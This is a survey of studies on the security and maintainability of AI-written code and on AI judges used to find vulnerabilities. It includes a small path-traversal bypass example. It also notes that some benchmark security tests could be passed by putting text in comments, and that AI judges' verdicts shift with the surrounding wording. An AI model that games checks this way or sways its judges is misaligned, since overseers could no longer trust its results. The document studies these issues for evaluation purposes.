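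The word "marginal" fits only the first upgrade in each proprietary family, which narrowed the gap by about 5 points. Over all four versions, the gap narrowed by about 22 points for GPT and 13 for Claude, while functional scores levelled off above 90%. On this benchmark, the GPT models became considerably safer but only slightly better at writing code that works, which is nearly the opposite of the title's claim. The title suits Llama better, because its security stagnated.

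Cannavale and colleagues generalized from Llama to open-weight models. But all five open-weight families that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested narrowed the gap significantly at k = 1, so Llama seems to be a poor guide to the others. Both studies still found that the gap persists, that log injection and response splitting remain almost universal, and that some newer proprietary models make memory errors that older ones avoided.

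### Agents working in whole projects

Each CWEval task involves writing a single function, but developers increasingly use coding agents, which are models that can read and edit a project's files and run commands. Other benchmarks test larger pieces of work, such as the complete web back ends in BaxBench. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that BaxBench's attacks succeed against around half of the back ends that pass its functional tests.

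*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks in which an agent must add a feature to a real project. Claude 4 Sonnet, run through the agent software SWE-Agent, did best on the functional tests, passing them on 57% of tasks. It passed both functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. This figure is for one agent with a model from 2025, but on average across all twelve combinations of model and agent software, under 10% of solutions passed both kinds of test. When agents were given hints about which weaknesses to avoid, the secure share rose by only about 3 percentage points, and the functional share fell by as much as 7.

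In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on a benchmark called LSCBench. They started from 150 vulnerabilities in real projects and removed the code around each one. The agent had to write a replacement from a description that never mentioned security. Each vulnerability became three tasks, for 450 in all. In one, the agent filled in the missing part of a function; in another, it wrote whole files; and in the third, it rebuilt a large part of the project.

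Many of the team's scenarios came from an existing collection. Their security experts found that some of its security tests searched the source code for certain text, so a program could pass by including that text in a comment. The experts rewrote these tests to attack the running program. They accepted a new set of tests only if the vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. They also pasted the lines of the repair into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that it still failed the security tests.

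The six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both functional and secure, at 25.1% of tasks, and the other five ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. At least one agent wrote functional and secure code on 198 of the 450 tasks.

In one task, agents had to rebuild a service that imports archives of YAML files. An agent using Kimi K3 wrote the code, found and fixed a bug with damaged archives, and tested its work thoroughly with 33 checks of its own, but nearly all of this testing was functional. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used a loader that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same loader and passed all the tests.

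Asking for security helped some of these agents considerably. Wu and colleagues added to every task a sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of solutions that were both functional and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 15.6 and 16.9 points for two other models, but by only 1.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The first three models could evidently avoid many flaws that they left in without the reminder. The reminder barely helped with flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as what information a website should keep private.

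### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5.6 Sol has a gap of 0.13 on CWEval and 0.64 on LSCBench. Some of the variation between headline figures comes from dividing by different totals, since 79.3% is a share of working solutions and 25.1% is a share of all tasks. But large differences remain when the figures are in the same form:

| Benchmark | Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
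|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 30% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 25% | 72% |
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 12% | 79% |

Task size alone can't explain the difference. According to Wu and colleagues, the average answer is 10 lines long in CWEval and 175 in SusVibes, while LSCBench removes an average of 155 lines in its smallest tasks and 4,120 in its largest. But every agent did at least as well on security in LSCBench's largest tasks as in its smallest. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding design, which led to the original vulnerability.

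The choice of flaws probably matters more. The public vulnerabilities in LSCBench come from real software whose developers had missed them, and the team deliberately favoured those with large, complicated repairs. The mix of weaknesses also strongly affects the score. The six agents produced functional and secure code in 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks but only 0.7% of attempts at tasks where the flaw exposed private information, so the same agents would score higher on a benchmark with more memory-safety tasks.

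Familiarity with the tasks may help a model on CWEval, if it has seen the safe solutions, but hurt it on LSCBench. In LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.

Low scores are not peculiar to LSCBench, which matters because some of its developers work on the Qwen models and one of those models took part. SecurityBrief reports on a study of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models with 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of answers were functional and free of the intended flaw. (Checkmarx, a security company, paid for the study but said it did not influence the design or conclusions.)

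None of these figures is a model's general rate of writing insecure code, and the most informative tasks are those that resemble the code one has to grade.

### Why Veracode sees little progress

Veracode (2025), a company that sells a static analyser, has tested models on the same 80 tasks since July 2025. That October, it reported a marked improvement only for OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) found that more than 150 models produced secure code in 55% of tasks overall, and called this a ceiling. A later report, *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026), gives an average of 56%. These results seem to contradict the improvement that Santos de Moura and colleagues found in all seven families.

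Veracode averages results across many kinds of models, whereas the longitudinal study compares each model with earlier ones from the same family. Veracode's average can therefore stay flat while the best models improve. In the later report, GPT-5.5 scored 68%, but more than half of the models scored between 50% and 53%.

Veracode also grades the code with its own static analyser, and it reports correct syntax as its measure of working code, though a program with correct syntax can still do the wrong thing. Suppose an older model writes 100 programs, of which 50 work and 25 both work and are secure. If the analyser also finds no flaw in 30 of the broken programs, 55 pass the security check. A newer model writes 100 programs, of which 95 work and 53 both work and are secure. If two of its five broken programs also pass, it scores 55 too, even though it wrote more than twice as many programs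 that both work and are secure.

This example is invented, and Veracode's published averages don't show how much of the flatness comes from this cause. Differences in the tasks and errors by the analyser could also contribute. Veracode has a commercial interest in showing that generated code needs scanning, but that is no reason to dismiss its measurements. The longitudinal study is more relevant to someone who has to grade code that passes its tests, because it runs both functional and security tests on every program.

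### Flaws that nobody thought to test for

A passed security test shows only that one attack failed. Consider a fourth version of the file-reading function:

```python
def read_file(user, name):                      # Version D
    path = os.path.join(ROOT, user, name.replace("../", ""))
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return f.read()
```

Version D passes the three functional tests and a security test that requests `../ben/notes.txt` as Ana, so the score would record it as functional and secure. It passes the security test because it deletes the `../` and looks for the file inside Ana's folder. But Ana can still read Ben's file by requesting `....//ben/notes.txt`, since deleting the `../` in the middle leaves another `../` behind. She can also use the absolute path `/srv/files/ben/notes.txt`.

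A test that checks only the program's output can give the wrong verdict even when it uses the right attack. In an example from *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a safe program rejects a forbidden path and returns nothing, while an unsafe one tries to open the file, fails and also returns nothing. A test of Version A would have the same problem if Ben's file were missing from the test folder. Patir and colleagues therefore record which lines of the program ran and have an AI judge examine the record.

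Some flaws are hard to test for by running the code. In *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a panel of AI judges to check for weak cryptography and passwords written into the code. They also warn that a program can pass their tests and still be vulnerable to attacks the tests don't cover.

A tester who knows the two attacks on Version D can add tests for them in a few minutes, and those tests will work on every later answer to the same task. But someone has to think of the attack first, and LSCBench contains only vulnerabilities that somebody had already found.

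## Measuring maintainability and readability

No test can prove that a program is hard to read or change, so graders rely on less direct evidence. They can calculate a score from the code's structure, predict how people would rate it, or wait until someone has to change the code and see how hard that is. The last method gives the most convincing evidence but takes the longest.

### Complexity, duplication and code smells

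Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, counts not only `if` statements but every decision point (a place where the program can go one of two ways), and adds one. Formally, one draws the function as a graph, with a node for each step and an edge for each possible move from one step to the next. Then

complexity = edges − nodes + 2

This function calculates the cost of sending a parcel:

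```python
def shipping_cost(weight, express):
    if weight <= 1:
        cost = 5
    elif weight <= 5:
        cost = 9
    else:
        cost = 20
    if express:
        cost = cost * 2
    return cost
```

It has three decision points (`if`, `elif` and the second `if`), so its complexity is 4. The graph has ten edges and eight nodes, which gives the same answer. Another version does the same job in one line:

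```python
def shipping_cost(weight, express):
    return (5, 9, 20)[(weight > 1) + (weight > 5)] * (1 + express)
```

The complexity is now 1, the lowest possible score, because there are no decision points. But most people would find this version harder to follow. They have to know that Python treats "true" as 1 and "false" as 0 in arithmetic, and then work out that a parcel of 3 kg gets the second price in the list. A model trained to minimise complexity could learn to write code like this.

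Splitting a function can also improve the score without removing any decisions. A function with 11 decision points has a complexity of 12, and splitting it in two might produce functions with complexities of 6 and 7. The split helps the reader if each half has a clear purpose and hurts if the reader has to keep jumping between them, but the scores are the same either way.

There is no agreed limit above which a function is too complex. Radon, a popular tool for Python, treats 10 as the limit. CodeScene, a commercial analyser, normally reports a function at 9. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) lowered CodeScene's threshold to 4 to detect differences between small programs. The first parcel function would trigger a warning at 4 but not at 9.

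Duplication is the share of lines that are copies of other lines in the project. Some tools match copies even when variable names differ, but they may miss code that does the same job in a different form, such as the two branches of Version C, the confusing file-reading function from the first section.

A code smell is a pattern that suggests code will be hard to understand or extend, such as a very long function or deeply nested conditions. SonarQube, a widely used static analyser, reports code smells alongside possible bugs and security problems, and estimates how many minutes each would take to fix. CodeScene combines more than 25 smells into a score from 1 to 10 called CodeHealth. According to Borg and colleagues, files with low CodeHealth tend to have more defects and cost more to maintain, and the score matches expert ratings better than SonarQube's does. Borg works for CodeScene and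 co-wrote the studies behind these claims.

### Predicting what people find readable

Another approach is to train a model on people's opinions. In 2010, Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer published a readability model based on 120 people's ratings of 100 short pieces of Java code. The model used surface features such as line length, blank lines, comments and the number of names in a line. It distinguished more readable from less readable code about 80% of the time. Simone Scalabrino and colleagues later improved on such models by adding features based on the words used, such as whether the comments use the same terms as the code.

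Code can look readable and still be hard to understand. In 2017, Scalabrino and colleagues asked 46 people to study eight pieces of code each, then measured how long they took and how well they understood it. They compared these results with about 120 measures, including cyclomatic complexity and readability scores, and concluded that none captured how understandable the code was. The experiment was small and could have missed weak relationships. Still, a good readability score is better evidence of what people will say about code than of how well they will understand it.

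### What the scores say about generated code

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) uses SonarQube to compare Python solutions written by people with solutions written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The problems came from programming websites, at three levels of difficulty. GPT-4o solved them in three ways: from the problem alone, with human solutions to the same problem in the prompt, and after extra training on 240 examples.

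The human solutions accounted for 83% to 95% of the bugs that SonarQube reported at each level. The results for code smells were less favourable to GPT-4o. On introductory problems, the answers it wrote from the problem alone had more than twice as many smells as the human solutions. On competition problems, they had fewer smells overall but more that SonarQube rated "critical". Critical smells in these answers made up 7.4% of all the smells found at that level, while those in human code made up 5.0%. The answers GPT-4o wrote with human solutions in the prompt showed the same pattern.

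However, SonarQube's labels can be misleading. It rated one line critical for importing a whole library without using it, which is untidy but harmless in a short program. Its "bug" label is also doubtful. When the team ran 15 programs from each group, all 15 human solutions worked, though that group had by far the most reported bugs. Only 8 of the 15 answers written from the problem alone worked.

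The model with extra training had the fewest issues but the worst results, as only 7 of 15 programs worked. Its small share of the issues may be partly because it produced fewer programs, since it answered only 480 questions from a collection of 10,000. But a broken program can also be cleanly structured, just as it can resist an attack. Structural scores are therefore best compared among programs that pass the same functional tests.

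*Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (Szych and Schwerk, 2026) compared SonarQube's results with developers' opinions. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each made three attempts at building a complete program to compare DNA sequences and draw a family tree of species. SonarQube gave all nine programs an A for security, reliability and maintainability, so its grades did not distinguish them.

Szych and Schwerk then asked developers to review one program from each model and choose the one they would rather work on. Ten people responded:

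| Program | Tests passed (of 7) | Code smells | Debt ratio | Developers who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 11 | 0.2% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 6 | 0.3% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 6 | 0.7% | 0 |

The program most popular with the developers had the most code smells and passed the fewest tests. Szych and Schwerk suggest that it was written in a more developer-friendly way. SonarQube's debt ratio is the estimated time needed to fix the smells as a share of the time needed to write the program. Unlike the smell count, it ranks the three programs in the same order as the developers did. A long program can have more smells than a short one and still be cleaner, so raw counts are a poor way to compare programs of different lengths.

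With only three programs, the match and the six-to-four split could easily be coincidences. The clearest result is that nobody chose the GPT-4.1 program, even though it had an A for maintainability. Reviewers complained about its poor comments, missing documentation, chaotic structure and fixed values that should have been adjustable.

### Handing the code to another developer

Borg and colleagues tested maintainability more directly, in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new participants each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI. If AI assistance had made the code harder to maintain, the second group should have taken longer or produced worse code when extending the AI-assisted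 programs.

The team found no significant difference in completion time or code quality. Any advantage for the AI-assisted code was at most small and very uncertain. In the first phase, participants with an assistant had finished about 31% faster (comparing medians). On this task, assistance apparently saved the first developer time without making the second developer's work much harder.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Only about half of the participants took part in the second phase, and many of them worked with interruptions and had to estimate their own time. The team also did not assign AI use at random in the first phase. Participants who regularly used assistants kept using them and the others worked without them, so the two sets of programs came from different kinds of developers, though the analysis adjusted for Java skill.

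More importantly, the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. The assistants mostly completed lines or answered questions, and a person still put the program together. The second developer also inherited only one feature, so problems had little time to build up.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed real projects for longer. It studied projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. Cursor users can add a settings file to their project, so the researchers searched GitHub for these files and used the date of the first one as the adoption date. They found 806 projects that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not, and compared how the two groups changed over time.

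In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. This gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a static analyser rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high.

A project that grows faster will usually collect more warnings and more complexity, even if each new line is as good as the old ones. Growth probably explains part of these increases, but complexity still rose significantly after the researchers accounted for the pace of development. Projects whose warnings and complexity had increased also tended to develop more slowly afterwards. This is some of the better evidence that structural scores reflect real problems that slow development, although the study did not randomise which projects used Cursor. Half of the projects had three or fewer contributors, so the results may not apply to large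 teams.

### Agents that extend their own code

People still supervised the code in those projects. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent has to keep building on its own work with nobody reviewing it. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, more complicated search patterns and automatic corrections. An agent that designed its first version only for Python has to rework much of it.

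At each checkpoint, the agent receives the new requirements and its existing code, but not its earlier conversation or the tests. The team measures two things besides correctness. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complex functions. To calculate it, they first give each function a "mass":

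mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 3 and 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 72 and the small ones have a mass of 9 each, so erosion is 72/108, or 0.67. Splitting the large function into two with complexities of 6 and 7 would reduce erosion to zero.

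Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240. Each of seven options had its own nearly identical block of code, though one shared function would have been enough.

To see whether this is normal, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub in the same way:

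| | Agents' programs | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

The difference in erosion is large and hardly depends on how popular the GitHub projects are. The verbosity comparison is less fair, because the team wrote the 137 patterns partly to catch habits they had seen in agents' code. They also report that erosion grows about five times as fast in agents' code, but this compares growth per checkpoint, which adds a whole feature, with growth between two sampled edits to a GitHub project.

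It is less clear that erosion made the code harder to extend. The share of checkpoints at which the agents' code passed the core feature tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. Bad structure may have slowed the agents down, or the later checkpoints may have been harder.

A prompt experiment by Orlanski and colleagues is a better test of whether erosion hinders agents. They told three models to avoid wordy and over-engineered code. For GPT-5.5, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The other two models also had lower erosion but solved no more checkpoints than they did without the instruction. If erosion had been a major obstacle, the agents should have done better at later checkpoints. The instruction may have distracted them from getting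 the code right, which would hide any benefit from better structure. Even so, these results give no sign that reducing erosion made the programs easier for agents to extend. People might still find them easier to work with, but the benchmark did not test this.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests (sets of changes accepted into the company's code) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

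The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, AI had written about 90% of them. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Some of the increase had other causes, and the team's main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5.

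The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if the new code had been much worse. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. They are weak evidence about maintainability, because developers reverse a change when it breaks something and hardly ever because the code is hard to read. A confusing function that works can stay in the project for years. The researchers had no data on defects, outages or the effort needed to change the code later.

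Two other results are less reassuring. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, while pull requests of all kinds rose by a factor of 1.8. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired old bugs or bugs in the new AI-written code. People also reviewed less of the code. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. With fewer people reading the code, a decline in readability could go unnoticed for longer.

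### Why the results differ

The four studies of later changes seem to disagree:

| Study | Who changed the code later | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | New developers without AI | One task | No significant difference in time or quality |
| He and colleagues on Cursor | The project's developers, with Cursor available | Several months | Warnings up 30%, complexity up 41% |
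| Orlanski and colleagues | The same agent, unsupervised | 3 to 8 checkpoints | Erosion rose in 77% of runs |
| He and colleagues on the company | The company's developers, mostly with AI | Up to 28 months | No rise in the share of reversed changes |

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Nobody calculated complexity at the software company, and it could have risen sharply without any effect on reversed changes. The company's results therefore do not contradict the Cursor study's findings on quality.

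Borg and colleagues also used a structural score, CodeHealth, so the choice of measure does not explain why they found no decline. The amount of AI-written code is a more likely reason. Their participants inherited one feature, written by a person with some AI help, while Cursor's agent could change many files at a time for months. The agents in SlopCodeBench had the most freedom and produced code with about twice the erosion of ordinary projects. These results suggest, but do not establish, that structure gets worse as AI writes more of the code and people check less of it, because the studies also differ in their tools, tasks and programming languages.

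The two field studies conflict on speed. Cursor's effect on output disappeared after two months, whereas the company's developers were still getting faster after nine. If complexity slows development, as the Cursor study suggests, it should have slowed the company's developers too. They had newer models and no limits on their use, which may have made up for the slowdown. Much of the company's code was also new. In projects started since 2022, AI raised the number of pull requests by 44%, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The older projects also used older technology, so their age may not be the cause, but development on the new projects could also slow as they grow.

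Researchers could help settle this by repeating the experiment by Borg and colleagues with code that agents had already extended many times. They could record how long new developers took to make a change, and check whether changes took longer in programs with more complexity, duplication or erosion.

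## Using an AI judge to find security flaws

A security test checks only for the attack its writer had in mind. A language model acting as a judge can look for any kind of flaw, so it might notice one that nobody has written a test for. How well this works depends on the code the judge can see and the question it has to answer.

### Four ways to set up the judge

The simplest set-up is to show the judge one program and ask whether it is secure. A good judge should recognise path traversal when shown only Version A of the file-reading function, which opens whatever file the request names. But, like an analyser, it can't tell from the function alone who chooses `name`, so it has to guess whether A is dangerous. A is harmless if the rest of the program only passes in names from a fixed list.

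Another method is to show the judge two programs and ask which is more secure. Comparing A with B is fairly easy because B contains the check that A lacks. However, a comparison produces a winner even when both programs are unsafe. Version D, for example, is arguably better than A because it deletes `../`, but it still lets Ana reach Ben's files. The order of the programs can also affect the verdict, so it is best to show each pair in both orders.

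A narrower question, such as "Does this function allow path traversal?", names a specific weakness. The judge then has less to search for, but it may miss every other flaw, and someone has to know which weakness to name. A static analyser's warning can identify one. *RealSec-bench* (2026) gives a panel of models an analyser's warning and has them judge whether it is real. Another model then makes the final decision after seeing more of the surrounding code. This method could correct a false warning about B, but it can't catch a flaw that the analyser never reported.

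The most thorough set-up uses an agent that can read the whole project and run code. The agent could find the web page that calls `read_file`, confirm that `name` comes from the visitor, and request `....//ben/notes.txt` from Version D. If the request returns Ben's notes, the flaw is real, even if the judge's reasoning is unconvincing.

AI judges seem to be good at deciding whether an attack worked. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a judge that examined the results of attempted attacks had 99.1% precision and 97.2% recall. In one set of runs, strict rules recognised 50 of 106 successful attacks and the judge recognised 99. These scores measure how well the judge reads the evidence of an attack, which is much easier than finding the flaw.

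For flaws that are hard to demonstrate with an attack, Chen and colleagues take a majority vote among an odd number of judges. Voting helps when the judges make different mistakes, but it doesn't catch a flaw that most of them miss.

### Training a judge on labelled code

A small model can learn to judge code from examples labelled safe or vulnerable. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B as a reward model, which scores code so that another model can learn from the scores. They first trained it on labelled code with explanations written by GPT-4.1, then rewarded it for correct verdicts. The judge receives each program along with the name of the weakness to look for.

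On average across four sets of test code, this judge had a precision of 59.4% and a recall of 81.2%. Without the name of the weakness, precision fell slightly to 54.0% and recall to 78.8%. The explanations also mattered, because training on labels alone made the model worse than it was before training.

The team's main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

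The trained judge had an F1 score of 67.9%, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 66.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 65.1%. All three scores are close to what a judge would get by calling every program vulnerable without reading the code. About half of the test programs appear to be vulnerable, so such a judge would have about 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of about 66.7%.

F1 is misleading here because it doesn't count safe programs that the judge correctly identifies as safe. If exactly half of the programs are vulnerable, the trained judge flags 81% of the vulnerable ones and about 56% of the safe ones. Its verdicts are therefore somewhat informative, which may be enough to help in training, where many small signals add up, but they are a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a single program.

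*GoodVibe* (Thang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from training on security labels. Its judge is a version of Qwen3-0.6B, an even smaller model, and answers only 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. Before training, it flagged more than half of the safe programs. Afterwards it flagged under 16% of them, while still catching 95% of the vulnerable ones. These figures are averages for C++ and Java, and the project left out flaws that span several files.

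The choice of judge also affects how much progress a study reports. Thang and colleagues used their judge to evaluate a method of making models write safer code. In their main results, the share of C++ programs rated safe rose from 35% to 88%. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it rose less, from 46% to 76%. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate judge will raise mostly false alarms if flaws are rare. Suppose a judge reviews 10,000 patches, 5% of which contain a security flaw. If it catches 80% of the flawed patches and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it will raise 400 correct alarms and 950 false ones.

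- Of the 500 flawed patches, it flags 400 and misses 100.
- Of the 9,500 sound patches, it flags 950.

The judge raises 1,350 alarms, of which 400 are real, so its precision is only 30%. If half of the patches were flawed, as in many benchmarks, the same judge would raise 4,000 real alarms and 500 false ones, for a precision of 89%. In general, if s is the share of patches that are flawed,

precision = s × recall / (s × recall + (1 − s) × false-alarm rate)

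A benchmark's precision therefore says little about ordinary code unless flaws are equally common in both. This table applies the formula to the two trained judges, assuming they would be as accurate on the 10,000 patches as they were in their own tests:

| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 10% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
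| Thang and colleagues, after training | 95% | 16% | 475 | 1,520 | 24% |
| Wu and colleagues, reward model | 81% | about 56% | 406 | about 5,300 | 7% |

To reach 80% precision at the same recall, the judge in the invented example would have to lower its false-alarm rate to about 1%, or at most 100 false alarms.

A judge with 30% precision can still save work. Checking its 1,350 alarms finds 80% of the flaws, and only 1.2% of the remaining patches are flawed. But somebody has to check those alarms. In a post on Mozilla's use of AI to find flaws in Firefox, Willison (2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that anyone can easily prompt a model to find a "problem" in a project, while the maintainers need much more time to establish that the report is wrong.

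### Verdicts that depend on more than the code

A judge often receives other information along with the code, such as who wrote it or what an earlier scan found. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, keeping the code the same and changing only this surrounding text. It used reassuring and alarming versions of the task's wording, the description of the code's author and an earlier verdict.

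All eight models changed some of their verdicts. The task's wording had the largest effect on average, followed by the earlier verdict and then the author. Verdicts on flaws that took some reasoning to find were generally more affected than verdicts on flaws with an obvious pattern.

Alarming text made the models flag more safe code as well as more vulnerable code, but did not make them better at telling the two apart. Precision hardly changed, and models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the actual flaw. Higher recall after a prompt change may therefore mean only that the judge flags more code overall, which can be detected only by also measuring the false-alarm rate.

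A grader can leave out the author's name and any earlier verdicts, but every judge needs instructions, so their wording should at least be the same for all the programs in a comparison. Using a panel adds the risk that one judge's opinion will influence another's. In *RealSec-bench*, the final judge reads the other models' opinions before deciding, and these could influence it even though its instructions are to overrule them if the evidence contradicts them.

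A judge would be more useful if its confidence scores showed when it was likely to be wrong, because people could then check only the doubtful cases. This requires good calibration, which means that judgments given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Siddiq and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next estimate how likely their own code was to be secure, then ran functional and security tests on it. The study covers 36,000 programs.

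All three were overconfident. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence was about 46 percentage points higher than the share of its programs that were secure. In 34% of cases, it gave its code at least an 80% chance of being secure when the code was not.

These figures probably exaggerate the models' overconfidence about security. Siddiq and colleagues told each model to assume that the code passed its functional tests, but counted any program that failed those tests as insecure. A model could therefore judge a broken program's security correctly and still be marked wrong.

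Calibration was much worse when the models had to repair known vulnerabilities in real projects. In 70% to 83% of these cases, they were at least 80% confident in a patch that failed. The paper gives two sets of figures for the small programs, and the highest in either is 38%. Two of the models are old and none is among today's strongest, so newer models may be better calibrated. Still, a grader should test how reliable a model's stated confidence is on similar code before using it to decide which code to check.

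### How current models do on real software

The best evidence for AI judges comes from people who use the newest models to search large projects. Mozilla reports in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that its early attempts with models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false positives to be practical. Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in a single Firefox release. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that the official advisory credits Claude with only three numbered vulnerabilities, so many of the others may be less serious.

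The model found 271 real flaws, but we can't calculate its recall because nobody knows how many it missed. To measure recall, researchers have to test models on code with known flaws.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight frontier models as agents that review code for vulnerabilities. They collected 265 code changes from nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all of the changes had introduced a vulnerability that someone later reported. For most of them, the team confirmed this by running the same attack on the code before the change, after the change and after the repair. Each agent received the change, its description and the full project, but no hint about the flaw. To get credit, it had to explain the flaw's cause, not just point to its location.

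The agents found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three quarters, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. Maintainers had accepted all the flawed changes, so the best agents caught many flaws that the original reviewers had let through.

Claude Opus 5.5 also decided which explanations were correct, including its own. The team compared Opus's verdicts with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the two models agreed 96.9% of the time. When the team checked 25 of the disagreements by hand, it agreed with Opus on 21. These checks make large errors less likely, though both judges come from the same company.

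Yang and colleagues measured recall but not precision. They did not count an agent's other reports as false alarms, because those reports might describe real flaws that nobody has found yet. We therefore cannot calculate how many of these agents' alarms would be real in ordinary use.

Airbnb ran a similar test on its own code, described in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026). The test used vulnerabilities that the company had fixed after outside researchers, security firms or its own engineers found them. Many involved missing permission checks. Public benchmarks rarely cover flaws that depend on a company's internal software, such as its system for deciding who may see what.

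They tested three models in two ways. When the models were given the change that introduced a flaw, GPT-5.5 did best, finding 57% of 40 flaws. When they were given the whole project just before the repair, Sonnet 4.6 did best, finding 69% of 49. With so few cases, the true rates could easily be 12 to 15 percentage points higher or lower. The researchers had improved GPT-5.5's instructions by studying its failures, which may have fitted the instructions too closely to the test. They also left out flaws that arose from several changes together, which a reviewer of individual changes would probably find harder to catch.

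### Ability, context or the question?

Even the best of these agents missed more than a fifth of the known flaws. Agents might miss a flaw because they can't recognise it, can't see the relevant code, or aren't asked to look for security problems.

Missing context is the biggest problem for a judge that sees only one function. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes a vulnerability that depends on how other code calls the function and on settings elsewhere in the program, so neither a person nor an AI could tell from the function alone whether it was safe.

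Yet *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) found that giving a model related functions as well did not consistently improve its accuracy. It tested cheaper models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which may be worse at using the extra code.

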